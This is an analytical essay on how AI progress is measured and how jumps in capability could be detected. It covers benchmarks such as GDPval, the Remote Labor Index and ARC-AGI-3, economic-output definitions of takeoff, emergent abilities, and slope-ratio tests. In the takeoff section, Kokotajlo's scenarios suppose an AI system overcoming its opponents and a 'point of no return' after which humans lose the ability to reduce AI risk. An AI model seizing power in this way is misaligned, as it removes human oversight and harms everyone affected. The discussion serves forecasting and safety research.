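*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

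Each task's dollar value is its length multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. The main result is a percentage rather than a dollar amount. It is the share of comparisons in which the AI system's work was at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in October 2025, reached 47.6%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video production and computer games. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, and half cost $200 or less. A project counted as completed only if evaluators judged the AI system's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects.

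SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, contains only software jobs. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), it has more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance website Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total, or about $700 per task on average. The best models at the time could not solve most of them.

Developers have released much stronger models since these results came out. The results are still useful for comparing the benchmarks, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared in the same month and both covered GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

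Part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web research. Their own projects often require a system to check a moving image or a 3D design, which the systems did badly. The projects also take about four times longer on average than GDPval's tasks, and small chances of error compound over a long project.

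The two benchmarks also define success differently. A GDPval grader decides whether the AI's work or a professional's is better, so a flawed answer can win if the professional's is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, a whole project fails if it has one serious flaw. Evaluators found that 36% of the AI systems' submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

Neither percentage is a share of the economy. AI could not have replaced 47.6% of the $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's occupations earn, or about $1.4 trillion of labor, because GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge. Its instructions also include all the necessary background, whereas employees often have to work out for themselves what the task is. Models did worse when they were given less background.

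### Counting projects or counting dollars

The Remote Labor Index also has a score in dollars, which adds up what the freelancers charged for the projects an AI system completed. A system that completed every project would score $143,991.

| AI system | Projects completed | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
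| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

A few expensive projects can also produce a jump in earnings. The largest cost more than $10,000. If a new version of Manus completed the same projects as before plus one worth $10,000, its completion rate would rise from 2.5% to 2.9%, but its earnings would rise almost sevenfold.

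Mazeika and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings by having evaluators compare AI systems with each other. The ratings can reflect partial progress on projects that no system completes. Newer models generally had higher ratings, which showed steady improvement that was barely visible in the completion rate.

### The share of labor that AI can replace

A share of tasks has a clear meaning at both ends, since at 0% AI can replace no labor and at 100% it can replace all of it. But equal steps between these ends have very unequal effects. If AI does a share s of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest, that person can complete this many times as many jobs:

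- speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the job done by AI | Jobs completed per worker |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the share of work that is automated from 0% to 50% doubles a worker's output, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. If the share rises steadily, the speed-up therefore grows faster and faster.

The share also depends on the list of tasks. A fixed list, like Davidson's for 2020, allows comparison between years, but it misses the new work people move into when machines take over the old. Machines now do most of the farm work of 1800, but they have not replaced most labor. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next, whereas an AI system able to do all current remote work would probably have the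 general skills to learn new jobs too.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines an "Automated Coder" by an employer's choice rather than a list of tasks. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would fire all its human programmers rather than give it up. To estimate when such an AI will arrive, the group tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

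Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus one would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to the required 19.

The starting point is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey. Uplift minus one is 75 times as large at 4 as at 1.04, a difference equal to 31 months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate. The figures come from different groups of programmers, so the uncertainty about any one company is probably smaller, but it is still large compared with most claimed jumps in AI.

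### Revenue as a capability index

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and companies have strong reasons to track it. The AI Futures Project uses it as a third way to predict an Automated Coder, alongside uplift and time horizons. It found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI:

- growth in revenue = 10^(rise in ECI / 15)

One ECI point therefore corresponds to about 17% more revenue, and a model five points above the trend would correspond to slightly more than twice the expected revenue.

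This is a weak test of whether capability determines revenue. The ECI has been rising about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, so the two would fit a simple curve even if they were mostly unrelated. A lasting change in how fast the ECI rises, followed by a matching change in revenue growth, would be better evidence.

The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than develop new models. They expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that competition could hold down revenue while models keep improving. They added that revenue could rise without better models if companies run more trials of AI, or if suppliers lend customers money to buy from them.

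The group gives most weight to uplift, partly because the uplift an Automated Coder would bring is clearer than the money its developer would earn. All three methods gave similar arrival dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. However, they chose many of the inputs by judgment and acknowledge that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

### How much has output grown?

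AI's effect on total output may also be hard to measure. National statistics already measure output in money, which seems to avoid these problems, but statisticians need prices to add up different goods, and AI may change those prices enormously.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, drafting documents and repairing roofs, and people spend $50 on each, buying 50 units at $1 a unit. AI then makes drafting 100 times as plentiful at a hundredth of the price, while roof repair stays the same.

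| Task | Old quantity | New quantity | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 50 | 5,000 | $1 | $0.01 |
| Roof repair | 50 | 50 | $1 | $1 |

At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $5,050, or 50.5-fold. At the new prices, the old output is worth $50.50 and the new output $100, so output rises 1.98-fold. Both calculations are correct. They differ because each of the 5,000 drafts counts as a dollar at the old prices and a cent at the new ones.

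Economists often take the geometric mean of the two results, called a Fisher index, which gives a tenfold rise here. Updating the prices frequently during a gradual change would also give a tenfold rise if people always spent half their money on each task.

The choice greatly affects the size of a jump. If output had been growing 3% a year and the whole change happened overnight, the jump would equal 133 years of growth at old prices, 78 years on the Fisher index and 23 years at new prices. If drafting instead became 10,000 times as plentiful at a ten-thousandth of the price, the jump would be 288 years at old prices but still only 23 years at new ones. At new prices, output in this example can never more than double, however good AI becomes at drafting, because roof repair makes up half the spending.

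Revenue doesn't rise at all in either case. People spend $50 on drafting before and after.

The Remote Labor Index's "autoflation" measure works like the calculation at new prices. It is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of a fixed set of projects if each project goes to the cheapest person or AI system that can complete it. In the two-task example, the original 50 drafts and 50 repairs would cost $50.50 instead of $100, so autoflation would be 49.5%. The 4,950 extra drafts don't count because they weren't in the original set.

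Economists have met a related problem with earlier technologies. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared conventional price indexes for lighting with the price of light. Conventional indexes can follow the prices of lamps and fuel but miss much of the gain when people switch to lamps that give far more light for the money. He found that these indexes had understated the growth in lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800. Over about 190 years, that is an error of nearly 4% a year, which is faster than most economies grow.

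Nordhaus could detect the error because light from a candle and light from an electric lamp can be measured in the same physical unit. Legal advice and software have no such unit. If AI made legal advice both cheaper and better, statisticians would have to judge how much better it was, which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

### Why value and ability can move separately

A small gain in ability can lead to a sudden change in use. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, and checking an AI system's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt is bad, the expert has to do the whole task anyway. With a success rate of p, the expected time is:

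- expected hours = 1 + 7 × (1 − p)

At a success rate of 10%, using AI takes 7.3 hours on average, which is longer than working without it. At 20%, it takes 6.6 hours. The break-even point is one in seven, or about 14%, so a modest improvement that crosses it can raise the share of these tasks on which experts try AI from zero to 100%, even though the time saved is small at first.

Prices have thresholds too. If a person charges $50 for a job and an equally good AI system costs $60, customers have no reason to switch. Cutting the system's price to $40 could lead all of them to switch, even though its ability hasn't changed.

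Automating the last task in a job can increase output more than automating all the others, even if that task is only slightly harder than the one before. In the earlier table of jobs completed per worker, a worker whose job is 99% automated can complete at most 100 times as many jobs as one person working alone. Automating the last 1% removes that limit, and output then depends on how many copies of the AI system a company can run.

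Value can also lag far behind ability. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aircraft and computers often took years or decades to spread, because people had to change regulations and ways of working. A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that a new general-purpose technology may reduce output at first, while companies pay to reorganize. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, even if AI tools become very strong.

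A shortage of chips has a similar effect. If a new model could do the work of ten million people but there are only enough chips to run 100,000 copies, most of the new ability will not appear in output until companies build more chips. Until then, the developer may raise its prices, so revenue could jump while output barely rises.

### The dispute over doublings of world output

AI Impacts describes takeoff as the change from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Many discussions of its speed use a definition from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) that refers only to economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year doubling takes 23 years.

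Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI first, which would already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as AGI would.

This definition has clear thresholds in advance and requires a price index rather than a capability index. In the example of drafting and roof repair, output more than doubles at old prices but falls just short of doubling at new ones, so there may be no single answer to whether output has doubled.

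*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could also fail the test. Suppose AI output grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays the same.

| Year | Output of AI | Rest of the economy | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 4% |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 43% |
| 4 | 500 | 100 | 600 | 300% |

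Total output quadruples in the final year after growing by only half in the years before. This takeoff counts as fast if a slow one requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Yet AI output stayed on its trend throughout, and was at first too small to affect the total.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, makes a different objection. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both this point and faster economic growth, but the two might depend on different advances and follow them after different delays. He therefore sees no reason to expect the two at the same time, and thinks the point of no return could easily come first.

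Winning political power might take only one extremely capable system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run. But speeding up the world economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, as well as new factories and products. Governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling access to them.

Kokotajlo cites European colonization as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not grow much faster until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. One could also object that European technology was improving long before 1850, so the precedent shows only that output can be a late signal.

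He also describes two scenarios in which output would be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. In the first, AI improves gradually, as everyone expects, but new products take years to spread. By the time they do, AI is so advanced that annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI overcomes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy immediately, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

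Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, people are worried about the risks, many projects are near the frontier, and the world has already become strange. This definition is closer to what he cares about but much harder to measure, and two people who saw the same events could disagree about how slow the takeoff was.

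In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was unconvinced and still expected output to speed up first. Christiano's main reply was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a new system and accelerate the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives. Kokotajlo found this helpful, but it didn't change his position much.

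The disagreement is therefore largely about delays, and past technologies are weak evidence about them if AI can speed up adoption. But if Christiano is right that delays will shrink, output becomes a worse guide to jumps in capability. Suppose an ability AI gains in 2030 takes five years to affect the economy, while one it gains in 2034 takes one year. Both would start to affect output in 2035, so four years of steady progress would appear in the statistics as a single jump.

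## Apparent jumps among many separate metrics

Steady progress can look like a jump on a single benchmark, because on some benchmarks a small rise in ability takes models from very low scores to very high ones. Researchers use so many benchmarks that scores on at least one are likely to be rising this quickly at any time.

### Steep and shallow benchmarks

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks in the ECI that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model has to gain this many points:

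- ECI points needed = 2 × ln 4 / slope

This is about 13 points for ARC-AGI and 35 for WeirdML. At the usual 14 points a year, the ARC-AGI gain would take eleven months and the WeirdML gain would take two and a half years.

Suppose the frontier rises by exactly 14 points every year and reaches 145.4 in year 3.

| Year | ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.4 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 131.4 | 5% | 25% |
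| 3 | 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 159.4 | 95% | 75% |

The year 3 model jumps 8.5 years ahead of a straight line through the first two scores on ARC-AGI and 0.7 years ahead on WeirdML, but shows no jump on the ECI. An exponential trend removes both jumps, but predicts an ARC-AGI score of over 1,000% in year 4. Neither of AI Impacts' two standard trends suits a score that has to level off at 100%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

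Researchers argued about this problem in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now long out of date. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores against training compute and found many tests on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. On short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

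The jumps in these charts occur as scale increases and may not be jumps over time. The largest GPT-3 model used almost 14 times as much training compute as the next largest. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of growth, so gradual improvement could look abrupt between two neighboring points.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most claimed emergent abilities to all-or-nothing scoring. One wrong digit makes a five-digit answer wrong, just as one mistake can ruin a long task. A model that gets each digit right with probability p therefore gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, if its errors are independent.

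| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct each one, and the improvement appeared gradual.

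They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Small tests can hide this, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This percentage would be less striking if most of the tests used those metrics, so experiments that change the metric are better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second metric with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and LaMDA's sudden gains disappeared.

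"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also shows that a jump can be created on purpose through the choice of metric. In one experiment, networks of different sizes learned to compress and reconstruct images, and their average error fell smoothly with size. But when the metric counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

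Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and they acknowledged that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four right digits out of five, so a sudden rise in accuracy can be a real jump in usefulness. The smoother metric is still valuable because it can show the jump is coming.

Wei and colleagues had already found hints of this on six BIG-Bench tasks. Small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let the researchers predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

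### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including the knowledge test MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2.

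Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. This metric is continuous, yet it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argued that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better model.

For example, suppose one model picks one of four options at random and assigns it a probability of 100%, while another assigns 25% to each option. Neither has any information about which option is correct, so both give the correct option an average probability of 25%. But the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second has 0.75, where lower is better. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting better at identifying the correct answer.

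In Du and colleagues' experiment, scores rose gradually after the threshold. This looks more like a change in the rate of improvement than a jump, although no one could have predicted it from the flat scores before the threshold.

There is some evidence of more abrupt changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values. On an addition task, the runs fell into two separate groups, even on a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains one large model sees only one run, so luck could make an ability appear earlier or later than expected.

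*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions during training in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. Researchers still don't know which changes in behavior reflect a change in how a model works.

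Much of this evidence concerns one skill during the training of one model, so it shows that a skill can appear suddenly but doesn't show that general capability can.

### Smooth averages of sudden gains

Averaging has the opposite effect to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an index is the average of 100 skills, each of which goes from 0% to 100% overnight, on dates spread at random over four years. The index gains about six points in a typical quarter, and between four and nine in most. It rises fairly smoothly even though no skill improves gradually. It would jump only if many skills arrived together. If 25 arrived on one day, the index would gain a year's worth of progress at once.

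Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in this way. In their model, knowledge consists of discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1). A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors on the rest, so:

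- avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

With α = 0.4, each doubling of the number of quanta removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss. Total loss therefore falls smoothly, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

To test this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small neural network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly.

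Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta, so the separate jumps would be hard to distinguish from gradual learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

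The theory is unproven for language models, but the artificial task shows that an index can rise smoothly while individual skills improve suddenly. The ECI's steady rise is therefore not evidence that a particular dangerous skill will develop gradually.

### Searching many metrics for a surprise

Researchers who check enough metrics will find a jump somewhere by chance. Suppose they follow 40 independent metrics, and a new model has a 5% chance of landing well off the trend on each one, even if nothing unusual has happened. The chance of at least one surprise is:

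- 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Evaluators should expect two surprises from every new model. If they write only about those two, readers will see a series of remarkable jumps. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, they would have to count a result as a surprise only if it had about a 0.13% chance or less of occurring on its metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same concern about BIG-Bench. It has at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around 10 families of models, which makes about 88,000 combinations (their paper gives the total as roughly a million). Some of these combinations would probably look emergent by chance.

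Real benchmarks are not independent, which changes the calculation. The table below covers three cases, in which the 40 metrics are independent, form ten groups of four that always move together, or all always move together.

| How the metrics move | At least one surprise | Ten or more surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 87% | 0.002% |
| In ten groups of four | 40% | 1.2% |
| All together | 5% | 5% |

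The expected number of surprises is two in every row. Correlation makes any false alarm less likely but a large cluster of them more likely. Ten surprises at once would be very unlikely if the metrics were independent, but much more likely if many of them were near-copies of one another.

How often two benchmarks depart from their trends at the same time depends on the correlation between those departures. The high correlations found in factor analysis don't measure this, because they come partly from newer models being better at almost everything.

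### Selection in the AI Impacts record

AI Impacts' count of historical jumps has a similar problem, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward for examples, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They describe the resulting cases as "heavily skewed" toward large jumps.

This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 possible metrics, or 2%, contain a large jump. If suggestions lead researchers to study 12 of those 20 and 28 of the others, they will find large jumps in 30% of their metrics.

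AI Impacts excluded obscure metrics that anyone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street. It also excluded close variations on metrics already known to have jumped. For example, explosive power per gram jumped with nuclear weapons, so that figure divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb would presumably have jumped too.

Selection distorts estimates of how often jumps occur more than it weakens the evidence for any one large jump. Searching through ordinary noise would not produce an explosive 6,800 years ahead of its trend, but a jump of 11 or 12 years in a noisy series could easily be the most surprising of many unremarkable results. Most claimed jumps in AI are much smaller than that, and people often notice a benchmark only because its chart has suddenly turned upward.

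### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had one of the steepest rises of 2026. The benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A system has to explore each game to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with them.

The scores below all use ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.

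| Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | At launch, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | By July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026 |

The first figure comes from ARC Prize's paper on the test, the second from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the others from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score rose from almost zero to nearly two-thirds within six months of the launch.

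The ECI rose much less dramatically, gaining about 11 points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and GPT-6 Astra. A gain of that size usually takes about nine months, but this one took seven, so the frontier was about two months ahead of the trend.

The two results could be reconciled if ARC-AGI-3 scores rise steeply with capability. If the benchmark followed the ECI's curve, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% over 11 ECI points would imply a slope of about 0.53, two and a half times that of the original ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% would then take about five ECI points, or four and a half months. The slope might be this steep because, as ARC Prize found, a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works.

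But we can't tell from one benchmark whether a jump reflects a steep curve or an unusual improvement at this kind of game. Claude Opus 5 far exceeded the previous best score on ARC-AGI-3 but only roughly matched earlier leaders on the two older versions of the test. Its scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 left little room for a further gain, so they don't show that the improvement was narrow.

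The jump is also hard to measure in years because the test is so new. Between the test's launch and Claude Opus 5, the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's further gain of 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months. It took less than a month and a half, so the jump is worth about three months of progress at the earlier rate. An exponential trend would have put the score above 100% by September, so measured against that trend there is no jump.

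The harness matters at least as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

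TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and summarizing older material instead of deleting it.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. If that result holds up, much of the ability needed to solve these games already existed in July, and GPT-6 Astra's lead on the Standard harness might come partly from keeping better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact.

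ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of frontier models. It also says the test is narrow and that its fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. The scores are good evidence of rapid progress at learning unfamiliar games, but the ECI suggests that general capability was only slightly ahead of its trend.

### What a general jump would look like

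The best evidence of a general jump would be many metrics, chosen beforehand, that all rise above their trends at the same time. Before a model comes out, researchers could list 40 benchmarks from different fields and fix the test harness and the method for extending each trend. Each benchmark would need enough past scores to show a trend, and the best existing models would need middling scores on it, so that a new model had room to do unexpectedly well.

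They should then compare how many months ahead of the trend the model is on each benchmark, rather than how many percentage points it gained. A model that rises from 145 to 150 on the ECI is expected to gain about 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML, although both gains represent four months of progress.

If the new model is well ahead on most of the 40 benchmarks, and by similar amounts, a general jump is a much better explanation than chance or one steep test. If it is well ahead only on tests in one field, as might be the case for Claude Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, the jump may be real but confined to that field.

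Researchers could check how often such clusters occurred among earlier models. If one in ten earlier frontier models was also well ahead of the trend on at least ten of the same benchmarks, another such model would not be very surprising.

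## Tests for a change of pace in 2024 and with Claude Mythos Preview

A change of pace is harder to notice than a jump because no single model has to stand out. To look for one, researchers fit two straight lines to the frontier, which meet at a date called the breakpoint, and compare their slopes:

- slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

Suppose an index stands at 100, 110, 120, 130, 150 and 170 in six successive years. A line through years 1 to 4 rises 10 points a year and a line through years 4 to 6 rises 20 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2.

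A computer can choose the breakpoint by trying many dates and keeping the one where the two lines fit best, so nobody has to guess when the pace changed. But the search makes false alarms more likely, because noisy data will often appear to bend at some date by chance.

### How often the test is wrong

Ho and colleagues tried this method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. A typical simulation had 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The simulated models began to improve faster in 2027, and the researchers checked how soon the slope ratio, calculated from the scores alone, passed a set threshold.

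With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took about as long to detect. Noise mattered much more, since raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level roughly quadrupled the detection time.

The test also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where the pace never changed, on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

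An alarm is more likely to be right when an acceleration was already likely. If the pace doubles in 100 of 1,000 cases and the test catches all of them, the test will also raise about 342 false alarms among the other 900, so only 23% of its alarms will be right. If the pace doubles in half of all cases, 72% will be right.

### The speed-up of 2024

On real data from 2023 onward, the best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 17 points a year on the ECI's published scale. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the breakpoint to mid-2024.

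A ratio of that size is weak evidence on its own, given how often the test raises false alarms. But the faster pace lasted. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI later found that the top ECI score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The score was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026. If one or two unusually good models had caused the apparent speedup, it should have faded as more models came out.

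Kwa and colleagues also found signs of acceleration in METR's time horizons. The doubling time appears to have fallen from about seven months to four in 2024, which would make the trend in the logarithm of task length 1.75 times as steep. METR's timed tasks are mostly different from the ECI's benchmarks, but many of the same models appear in both series, so the two results aren't fully independent.

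The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The estimated breakpoint is several months too early for this explanation, but the method probably can't date a change that precisely.

The 2024 change of pace appears on the ECI scale and on the logarithm of task length, but not on every scale. A fairly small distortion of the ECI would remove the bend, since each point above the April 2024 level would only have to be worth about half as much as a point below it. The bend appears at about the same date on both scales, which strengthens the case for a real change of pace.

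The test is useless on task length in plain minutes, where steady doubling always looks like an acceleration.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, raised the question of whether the pace had changed again. Anthropic considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that it offered access only to selected partners, for defensive use.

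Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, was the company's first to include a slope ratio. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 2 would be a sign that a model had reached this threshold, provided that AI had caused the faster progress.

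Anthropic calculated the ratio on a private version of the ECI, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. The trend included only Anthropic models that had set a new company record, and there were eight of these before Mythos Preview. The simulations used about 60 models a year, so their detection times don't apply to such a short series.

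Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

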